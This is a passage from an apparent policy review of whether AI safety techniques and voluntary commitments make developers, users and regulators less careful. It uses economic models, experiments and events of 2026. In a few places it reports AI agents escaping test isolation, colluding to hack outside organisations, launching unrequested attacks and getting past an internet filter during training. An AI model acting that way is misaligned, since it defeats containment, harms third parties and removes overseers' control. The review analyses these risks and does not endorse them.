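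The companies' positions also changed. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that nobody yet knew what standards to apply. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties, and for a power to block the release of models that failed. The same month a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill that would require large developers to undergo verification twice a year. In September OpenAI supported both Californian audit laws and, Xinhua reports, urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

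As the companies' safety work grew, two of the leading developers asked for more binding rules, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of political moral hazard predicts. Amodei's reason was that risks he had once considered abstract had become real. OpenAI made its request after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies may also have had commercial motives. One national rule could be easier to comply with than fifty state laws, and a demanding standard costs an established company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a new competitor. Requests for regulation also may not lead to it. In the same month that OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, it signed an accord that contained none.

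## AI safety techniques and the precautions of developers and users

A developer's strongest precaution is not to release a system at all. Safety techniques are particularly likely to weaken this precaution, because developers often make a system safer in order to release it. A developer may then release a system that is too dangerous for the public, even if it knows exactly how dangerous the system is.

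### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues explain this with the idea of a dangerous valley. Suppose that a developer would gain 10 from deploying a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain 20 and lose 1,000. On average, the developer profits from deployment if the chance of a catastrophe is below 10 per cent, since 10 per cent of 100 equals its gain, but society benefits only if the chance is below 2 per cent.

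| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 9% | +1 | Yes | −70 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −30 |
| 1% | +9 | Yes | +10 |

When the chance of harm is 15 per cent, the developer keeps the system in the laboratory and nobody is harmed. If a technique cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the developer deploys the system, at an expected loss to society of 30. If it cuts the chance to 1 per cent, society gains 10. The worst technique makes the system only just safe enough for the developer to deploy. Beyond that point, each further percentage point of safety is worth 10 to society, so cutting the chance from 9 to 5 per cent is worth 40. In this example, safety work can backfire only if the developer would otherwise have held the system back.

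The developer in this example has responded correctly to a lower risk, most of which falls on other people, so it has no false sense of security. An exaggerated promise might not affect its decision. If the promised chance of harm is 1 per cent and the true chance is 5, the developer would deploy at either figure. But a regulator with the power to block the release would approve it at 1 per cent and refuse it at 5, so the exaggeration does harm by misleading the regulator. It can lead the developer to deploy against its own interests only if the true chance is above 10 per cent. If the developer expects 8 per cent and the true figure is 12, it loses 2 on average and society loses 100.

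Guest and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may enter the valley without knowing it, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe precisely. They add that the valley can appear before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model that could be dangerous even in the laboratory. Their remedies include licences, which would let a regulator refuse a profitable deployment that was too risky, and tighter security around model weights, so that fewer people could decide to deploy the model. They also mention a "windfall clause", under which developers would give away profits above a very high threshold and so have less to gain from taking the risk.

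Liability could work too. If the developer in the example had to pay 500 rather than 100 for a catastrophe, it would deploy only when the chance of one was below 2 per cent, and the valley would disappear. But a large enough catastrophe would cost more than the company owns, and it couldn't pay the rest. A licence avoids this problem because the regulator decides before any harm occurs.

### When safer technology makes a race riskier

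A developer with rivals has another reason to deploy early. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to use a dangerous technology such as an AI weapon. In each round, both states decide whether to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. A state can reduce the risk by choosing a weaker version that it understands better, or by waiting for its knowledge to grow, which happens by chance. At the third and highest level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe.

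If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the state that wins the race loses nothing and the other loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the hostility between them. Losing the race is therefore always better than a disaster, but only slightly better when hostility is high.

In one worked case, hostility is low (*e* = 0.3), one state is ahead, and a version one step below the best a state can build carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. The states' choices then depend on the risk of the most powerful version each can build. If this risk is above about 20 per cent, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use only a weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind still waits, but the leader uses a weaker version, and both use their most powerful versions if they draw level. Below about 17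 per cent, both use their most powerful versions throughout. An improvement that cuts the risk from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. Once both states always use their most powerful versions, further improvements make a disaster less likely.

The same thing happens at higher hostility (*e* = 0.6), but the states keep using their most powerful versions at risks that would have made less hostile rivals hold back. This makes safety improvements more likely to help, as they do when a developer would have deployed anyway, although hostility itself never makes the race safer in the model.

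These results assume that both states know the risks exactly, so the extra danger doesn't depend on anyone overselling a technique. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation rather than moral hazard. The results also assume that the rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither would want to abandon, so real rivals could behave more dangerously.

They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it cuts the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states use that one instead. This advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows whether today's developers are closer to the cautious states or the reckless ones, and keeping a safety method secret from reckless rivals would do harm. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a similar problem among companies. If everyone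 learns of a breakthrough that makes many but not all AI systems safe, companies might deploy more systems, including some that the breakthrough didn't fix.

Safety also competes with performance for a developer's money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between the two:

Performance = *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^*β*

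Safety = *A* × (computing power spent on safety)^*α* ÷ (performance)^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results grow as spending increases. *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a powerful system safe than a weak one. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, safety rises by about 19 per cent if *θ* is 0.5 but falls by about 16 per cent if *θ* is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

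A safety method that saved a developer money could have an effect similar to that of cheaper computing power if the developer spent the savings on performance. A mere promise could also matter, because developers in the model can be wrong about *A*. A developer who overestimates *A* thinks safety is cheap and sees less need to invest in it. A promised technique that raised this estimate without raising *A* would have the effect of personal moral hazard.

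Jensen and colleagues also modelled a subsidy for one developer's computing power. A small subsidy can reduce safety, but a large enough one leaves rivals unable to compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety and the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. Such a large subsidy would also hand the technology to one company, a danger the model leaves out. Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more worried about safety than its rivals often makes matters worse. These findings come from numerical solutions for assumed values of *α*, *β* and *θ*, and nobody knows the true values for AI.

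### An experiment with paid participants

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company that had gone furthest at the end won a prize of 100 points, which tied companies shared.

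Players who chose Unsafe and then won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Players' caution did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, tended to choose Unsafe more often. But from the second round on, the gap between this group and the others was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for earlier moves and race position.

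The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the full analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other version, it was not significant (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions failed, and they warn against treating either as proof of causation.

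If people barely respond when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent, they may not become much more reckless when a technique reduces it from 90 to 60. Personal moral hazard would then be small, and the technique would keep most of its benefit.

But the rules of the game may explain why players responded so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the riskiest group, one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. A player who takes that risk can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. Caution would therefore have meant giving up a large expected gain in all three groups.

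Real developers also differ from the players in ways that could change the result in either direction. The players knew the exact risk and heard no promises about it, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an exaggerated claim. They risked only their own winnings, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on others. And every player had a rival, so we can't tell how much more careful they would have been without one.

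### How a weak rule reduces care upstream

Rules can also change how much care a developer takes, even when they apply to somebody else. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer of a general-purpose system shares revenue with the specialists who adapt it. Each side pays for its own safety work and would prefer the other to do more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any rule the developer brings a system to a safety level of 4 and a specialist raises it to 6. A regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 5. The product already exceeds this standard, but the rule still lowers its final safety level from 6 to 5. The developer can now stop at 2, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 5 to sell it. Without the rule, a developer who stopped at 2 would have risked the specialist not making up the difference, and both would then have earned less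 from a less safe product.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in this way whenever costs follow a quadratic curve and companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The proof allows for safety work making performance more expensive, up to a limit. In the model, rules backfire only if they require no more safety than the market would have provided, and a rule that binds only the developer never backfires. Suitable standards for both companies work better because neither has to worry that the other will take advantage, and profits can rise too.

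The model shows how a legislature's reaction to a promised technique could make developers less careful even if the developers don't believe in the technique. Suppose strong standards apply to everyone, and legislators decide that a new safeguard justifies exempting the makers of general-purpose systems. If the legislators also weaken the standard for hospitals and banks that adapt those systems, the makers may cut their safety work because their customers now have to do it.

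However, the model implies that repealing a weak rule on specialists could improve safety, which is awkward for supporters of regulation. It also represents safety as a single number that a regulator can check, which is far from true of AI.

### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies gave up some precautions and introduced others. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and relied instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

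Competition explains this change better than trust in a technique does, because the new condition is about rivals rather than whether any safeguard works. Dropping the pledge also makes more sense if Anthropic thought it might one day have to pause, since a company confident in its safeguards would never have expected to need to.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to the view that one company can't achieve much by holding back. It models three AI laboratories while AI systems progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. In the model, this progress takes 18 months if the laboratories race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that slowed all three would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, its rivals slow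 only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

Gan also separates two reasons for racing. Each laboratory wants to win a commercial prize, and each ignores much of the danger that its speed creates for the others. In the model, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. Both results are averages over the two orders in which the reasons can be removed. Gan took the 75 per cent chance and the 18 months from a published scenario and chose other values to make the model produce a race. Neither the 75 nor the 25 per cent is an estimate of the real danger.

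In this model, requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, a far smaller reduction than the common rule on speed achieves. Gan expects that the White House accord won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

Error played a larger part in the year's accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

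The word "misconfigured" suggests that Anthropic's staff made mistakes, but trust in isolation, a safety technique, also mattered. A company would be unlikely to let an agent practise hacking unless it believed that the test environment would contain it. That trust would have been reasonable if the isolation had worked. The tests were dangerous, but they were meant as a precaution, since developers need to know what their systems can do before releasing them. Competition may have left staff less time to check the set-up, but that is a guess.

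The companies responded by becoming more careful. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions suggest that competition doesn't always prevent developers from slowing down. But the pauses were short and covered only some of the companies' work, and each company may have found it easier to pause because its rival had too.

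The pauses also suggest that developers respond more strongly to a visible failure than the experiment's players did to a stated risk. A failure that harms another company can bring lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, none of which the players faced when they read a percentage in their instructions.

OpenAI's next release depended heavily on safeguards. On 1 September the company said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical", and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version with some safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that this earlier version carried out attacks nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per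 cent for an older model.

This release comes closest, of the year's decisions, to a company relaxing its precautions because it trusts a safety technique. The safeguards may justify the release, and keeping the full model from most users is a substantial precaution. But a failed safeguard can do more harm when the underlying model is more dangerous. If the safeguards are good enough for OpenAI to profit but not good enough for everyone else, the release is in the dangerous valley. Outsiders can't calculate whether it is from the published figures.

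Later in September OpenAI found that an agent in training had got past a filter that limited its internet access. Only weeks earlier, the company had strengthened its controls and restarted its largest training run. It may have trusted the new controls too much, although the agent may have been part of a different run. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

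### How closely users watch AI agents

People who use AI agents also have to decide how closely to supervise them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write code, change files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have a similar problem.

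Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure doesn't show how many they read. Most requests are probably for routine commands, so even a careful user might approve nearly all of them. If 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, the 30 that users refused could have included all 10 or none. To measure how much protection the requests provide, we would need to know what share of dangerous requests users approve.

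Anthropic also studied how supervision changes with experience. New users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. For users with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. This saves time but protects less against fast, irreversible actions.

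If users trusted the agent because of a promise, we would expect them to give it much more freedom as soon as Anthropic announced a better model, whereas trust based on experience should lead to a more gradual change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest periods for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that experience mattered more than announcements. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also describes a steady accumulation of trust, but warns that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed.

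Trust based on experience can still be excessive. Someone who has used an agent for 750 sessions without a serious accident can be reasonably confident only that serious accidents happen in fewer than about one session in 250. That rate may be good enough for small programming jobs, where most mistakes are easy to correct, but it would be far too high for an agent that could delete a company's records.

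In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several of its subscription plans. In this mode, Claude Code acts without asking permission each time. Anthropic said that auto mode had matched or outperformed human review on every measure it tested. If so, relaxing this precaution was justified, because a tired person who approves almost everything provides little protection. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, since people at its business customers who used it completed about 25 per cent more batches of code changes.

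Users who accept the new default are relying on Anthropic's claim about the technique, whatever their own experience. Anthropic also changed the default for all these subscribers at once, much as a legislature can remove a protection for everyone with a single vote. Users can switch back to approving each action, but those who never noticed the change won't know to do so.

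## Voluntary company programmes and officials' support for regulation

Officials seldom explain fully why they drop a rule, so the history of AI legislation can't show how much a safety announcement influences them. Researchers can get closer with an experiment that tells officials about companies' voluntary measures and asks whether they still want a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz did this for environmental rules in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They questioned real officials, whereas some geoengineering studies use games in which ordinary participants play the policymaker.

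They wanted to test the theory that companies may do more than the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary. Malhotra summarised this theory in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019).

### The experiment

Respondents read brief arguments for and against a strict environmental rule and said whether the government should adopt the rule. They then read that companies had voluntarily gone beyond their legal duties, and answered again. The researchers randomly varied whether all the companies in the industry took part or only half, and whether their measures were modest or substantial. Finally, respondents considered the same measures with the other level of participation. The researchers put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

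| Issue | Proposed rule | Modest voluntary measure | Substantial voluntary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| New cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonicotinoid insecticides | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to farmers whose crops attract bees |
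| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds might be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the modest measures added little to existing duties. Insecticide labels, for example, already had to explain how to avoid harming bees. Closing 20 per cent of the tuna's waters, however, would have been a large step when only 2 or 3 per cent of the world's oceans had such protection.

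Malhotra and colleagues surveyed voters, environmental activists and officials. The voters were a sample of 1,708 American adults, weighted to match the population. The activists were 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. Among officials, 923 completed a survey in 2015 and 608 completed another in 2016. They included mayors, legislators, civil servants and political staff.

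Only about 9 per cent of the officials invited to the first survey completed it, and 6 per cent of those invited to the second. Roughly three-quarters of the first group and four-fifths of the second worked in local government. The effects in the first group did not vary much between levels of government, but it included only about 100 federal officials, too few to say much about Congress or federal agencies.

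### How far support fell

Support for regulation fell in all three groups when every company took part. The table shows the change in points for activists and the first group of officials. Each range covers separate estimates for the first, second and third issues people considered.

| Group | All companies, substantial measures | All companies, modest measures | Half the companies, substantial measures | Half the companies, modest measures |
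|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Voters also reacted more strongly when all the companies took part, but they did not distinguish between modest and substantial measures. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the tuna and insecticide questions in 2018 with about 2,000 adults for each issue. They found little sign that asking people the same question twice distorted the results.

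Officials' support fell about 60 per cent as much as Audubon supporters' did. This doesn't prove that officials are harder to reassure, since committed environmentalists may have had more support to lose. But a fall of 7 to 10 points in response to modest measures could matter in a close vote.

In the 2016 survey, Malhotra and colleagues tested officials' reactions to five levels of company participation. On the first issue each official considered, support for regulation fell by only 1 point when 50 or 55 per cent of companies took part, but by 5 points at 75 per cent, 8 points at 95 per cent and 16 points at 100 per cent. The step from 95 to 100 per cent made the most difference for car fuel efficiency, where the fall grew from 6 points to 15. For plastic packaging, it grew only from 10 to 11.

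Across the six issues, officials' support for regulation hardly changed after substantial measures by half the companies, while modest measures by all of them lowered it by 7 to 10 points. The smaller effect of programmes covering half an industry can't be fully explained by their solving less of the problem. If tuna companies are all the same size, half of them avoiding 40 per cent of the waters would protect roughly as many fish as all of them avoiding 20 per cent. For wind turbines, half the companies cutting bird deaths by 60 per cent would save more birds than all of them cutting deaths by 25 per cent.

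People seem to care whether any company is refusing to cooperate, as well as how much harm remains. This is reasonable up to a point. A law can force reluctant companies to act, so it is less necessary if none are reluctant. Companies that refuse can also undercut those that take part, which may eventually stop. Some respondents may simply think it unfair that half an industry should bear the cost. We can't tell from the size of the effects which of these reasons matters most.

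The design of the experiment may also have exaggerated the importance of full participation. Most of the analysis includes answers that officials gave after seeing both versions, and a programme that half the companies join may look worse to someone who has also seen one that they all join. When the researchers counted only each official's first issue and first voluntary programme, support fell by 9 points if all the companies took part and by 4 points if half did. Partial participation may therefore reassure officials a little when they have not seen full participation. Malhotra and colleagues wrote in the 2017 version of the paper that support fell only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published version they wrote more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all of them did.

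### From company programmes to promised techniques

Applying these results to AI requires several assumptions. Malhotra and colleagues measured what officials said in a survey, not how they voted when lobbyists, party leaders and angry constituents were pressing them. The proposed rules were also drastic, and an official who no longer supports a ban might still favour a milder law.

More importantly, the experiment was about company action, not an announced technique. Respondents had to assume that companies would take the voluntary steps, so they had little reason to ask whether a promise would fail. Officials might discount a laboratory's claim that it will soon be able to control a dangerous system. Or they might be more easily impressed by it, because they can picture closing part of an ocean to fishing but few can assess a training method.

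The experiment can't show how much of the fall in support was political moral hazard and how much was warranted. But the comparison between half and whole industries suggests that officials don't adjust their support in proportion to the harm avoided. If they react the same way to AI, a weak safety technique that every leading developer adopts could reduce support for rules more than a strong one that only half of them use. So far, a handful of AI companies have made voluntary commitments, but these include most of the best-known American developers, and officials might think of them as the whole industry.

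### Why a regulator might wait

A government may delay a rule even when nobody has misled it, because it hopes that companies will act first. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled this as a contest over time between a company, activists who can boycott it and a government that can regulate it. The government must pay to write and administer a rule, but saves that money if the company restrains itself. In an earlier version, Egorov and Harstad (2015) stated that the possibility of self-regulation leads to delay because of this saving.

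A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a rule costs the government 10 and that society suffers harm of 1 for every month that neither the government nor the company acts. If the government sees a 20 per cent chance that the company will act within a month, waiting that month causes harm of 1 but saves the government 2 on average, so it waits. If the chance is only 5 per cent, waiting saves 0.5 on average, so the government should regulate immediately.

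A promised technique could delay the rule by raising the government's estimate of the monthly chance that the company will act from 5 to 20 per cent. If the true chance remained at 5 per cent and the government never revised its estimate, the company would take 20 months on average to act, and society would suffer about 20 in harm to save a cost of 10. A sensible government would revise its estimate as the months passed, but each new promise could persuade it to wait again.

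The company in Egorov and Harstad's model also responds to the government. When a regulator is active, the company restrains itself to forestall a rule, and having that option benefits the company and harms the activists. When no regulator is active, the company acts to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit at the company's expense. Voluntary action can therefore depend on a credible threat of regulation. If an AI company's safety promises persuade legislators to withdraw that threat, the company loses one of its reasons to keep the promises.

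Egorov and Harstad say their model is consistent with the greater use of self-regulation in the United States and of public regulation in Europe. This is weak support, because the two regions differ in many other ways. The model also does not imply that the delay is always harmful. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of how company conduct affects support for legislation, acknowledges that society can gain if self-regulation costs less than a law. But the companies must make a real effort, and a law might still have achieved more.

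### Lighter scrutiny in the 33/50 programme

Regulators can also relax by enforcing a rule less, without changing it. Evidence of this comes from the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. McGuire and Hoang explain that companies already had to report these releases to a public register, so outsiders could compare promises with results.

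Companies joined voluntarily and could break their commitments without penalty. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the EPA said it would not reward participants with lighter oversight or enforcement. But Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that participants received less regulatory scrutiny and that companies joined partly because they expected this. They also found that the programme reduced pollution.

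This is stronger evidence than a survey in one respect, because it concerns what regulators did. But it doesn't show that they relaxed too much. An inspector with limited time may be right to visit other factories if participants are polluting less. The programme looks more like a bargain, in which companies reduced pollution and regulators left them alone, than like officials having a false sense of security.

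Still, this relaxation was much harder to see than the legal protection proposed in California's SB 813, because the legal limits on pollution stayed the same and the EPA had publicly denied that participants would get special treatment. An AI regulator could similarly leave a law in place but investigate certified developers less often, and anyone who looked only at the law would miss the change.

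Innes and Sam also found that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with more environmentalists. That fits Egorov and Harstad's view that companies restrain themselves under outside pressure. A safety programme that reassured activists could weaken the pressure that led companies to join. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment, activists' support for regulation fell more than officials' support did.

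### Attitudes to AI regulation

No published study appears to have tested whether announcing an AI safety technique changes support for binding rules. Malhotra and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show one group of officials a company's announcement, show a second group independent evidence of how well the technique works, and tell a third group nothing, then ask all of them about the same AI bill. If the announcement alone lowered support as much as strong evidence did, that would be a clear sign of political moral hazard.

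The closest large experiment tested public views on who should write AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between two proposals at a time for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

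Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Their preference for governments over firms was about a quarter as large. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States clearly preferred governments, while those in India and South Africa had no significant preference and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. For AI at work, respondents across the seven countries showed no clear preference between governments and firms.

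This suggests that many people want safety but care less about who provides it, which could make voluntary measures politically effective. However, the firms in this experiment were writing rules, and respondents may have assumed that somebody would enforce them. Respondents also received no information about how well companies had already reduced the risk. People who saw AI as riskier supported regulation more strongly, so a technique that made AI seem safer might reduce their support. But the survey measured these attitudes only once, and a correlation across people can't show how any one of them would react to news of such a technique.

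*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people with high trust in AI may be less supportive of government intervention, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Both results can be right, since someone may trust AI without trusting the firms that make it. If so, a demonstration that a system behaves well might weaken support for regulation more than a company's assurance that it does.

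Officials' support for AI regulation rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

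OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be helpful and to refuse many harmful requests, yet its success did not make local officials complacent about regulation. This does little to support Guest and colleagues' worry about well-behaved chatbots. But the evidence compares officials' views over a year in which AI also became much more capable and prominent, so support might have risen further if ChatGPT had behaved worse. Hatz and colleagues finished their second survey before the White House commitments of July 2023, so it can't show how officials reacted to those promises.

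In the same surveys, 52 per cent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30 per cent felt adequately informed. Officials who can't judge a technique may rely on the company that announces it, or on whichever adviser reaches them first. They may also become more cautious because they know how little they understand.

One AI experiment varied what people heard about safeguards, although it concerned the welfare of the AI rather than human safety. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a company whose largest model had subjective experience. Some heard that there were safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some heard that there were none, and some heard nothing about safeguards. Among the public, 48 per cent supported the company's project when they heard there were safeguards,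 21 per cent when they heard there were none, and 42 per cent when they heard nothing about them.

The difference in support between hearing about safeguards and hearing nothing was small enough to be chance. News that safeguards were missing had a much larger effect. If people react similarly to risks to humans, a developer may gain little public support by announcing a safeguard but lose a lot if somebody reveals that it has none. However, the experiment measured support for a company's project, and people can welcome a safer project while still wanting a law to govern it.

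## Solar geoengineering and carbon capture in climate policy

Climate researchers have tested whether people do less about greenhouse gas emissions once they know of a technology that might limit the damage. AI research still lacks tests of this kind. Most of the climate tests concern solar geoengineering, but carbon capture has a longer record in government policy.

Solar geoengineering would reflect sunlight away from the Earth, probably with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It would act quickly and cost little, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans, and temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped.

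Carbon capture and storage separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and pumps it underground. Its promoters have promised cuts of up to 90 per cent in a fossil-fuel plant's emissions, but few plants use it. The technology does reduce emissions where it is installed, so the worry is that governments will rely on capture projects that are never built.

### Why Lin expected weaker climate policy

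By 2013 many commentators had stopped worrying that geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions. A British House of Commons committee wrote in 2010 that this fear was not "evidence-based", and that research into geoengineering might equally persuade people to take global warming seriously. Lin thought the evidence for this view was thin. Some of it came from a British public dialogue whose participants wanted to combine geoengineering with emission cuts, but they were talking about mild methods, such as turning plant material into charcoal. When they discussed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, they called it "controllable" and easy to switch off, although the organisers had explained its difficulties.

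Lin expected several biases to make geoengineering look better than it is. People tend to be too optimistic when they are uncertain, and they give little weight to harm in the distant future. They like to feel in control, and a technology that one country could deploy alone offers more control than a treaty that nearly every country must obey. They also tend to assume that anything with large benefits has small risks, so calling geoengineering a "solution" could hide its dangers.

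Lin also expected people's values to matter. Americans who value individual initiative and established authority are more likely to doubt climate science, partly because accepting it seems to imply more regulation. Geoengineering fits their faith in technology. Researchers had found that such people were more open to evidence of global warming when they heard about nuclear power as a possible remedy, and Lin thought geoengineering could have a similar appeal. He concluded that climate sceptics were especially likely to prefer geoengineering to emission cuts.

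This part of his argument is less convincing. Sceptics who already opposed emission rules have little support to withdraw, and if geoengineering persuaded them that warming was real, they might accept some rules. People who currently favour cutting emissions could do the most harm by relaxing their support.

Lin's argument about politicians depends less on psychology. Cutting emissions imposes costs on voters now, so elected officials find it easier to point to a technology that may later make the sacrifice unnecessary. Even officials who know the public's hopes are too high have little reason to correct them. This would be political moral hazard, and it could happen even if most citizens stayed as committed to emission cuts as before.

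### Games with real money

*Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes an experiment on how people respond to geoengineering when their own money is at stake. The researchers recruited participants online and put them in groups of five. Four were "citizens" with 100 tokens each, worth a cent apiece, and the fifth was a "policymaker" with 60. A simulated disaster would wipe out everyone's tokens unless the citizens together gave up 160 of theirs, an average of 40 each.

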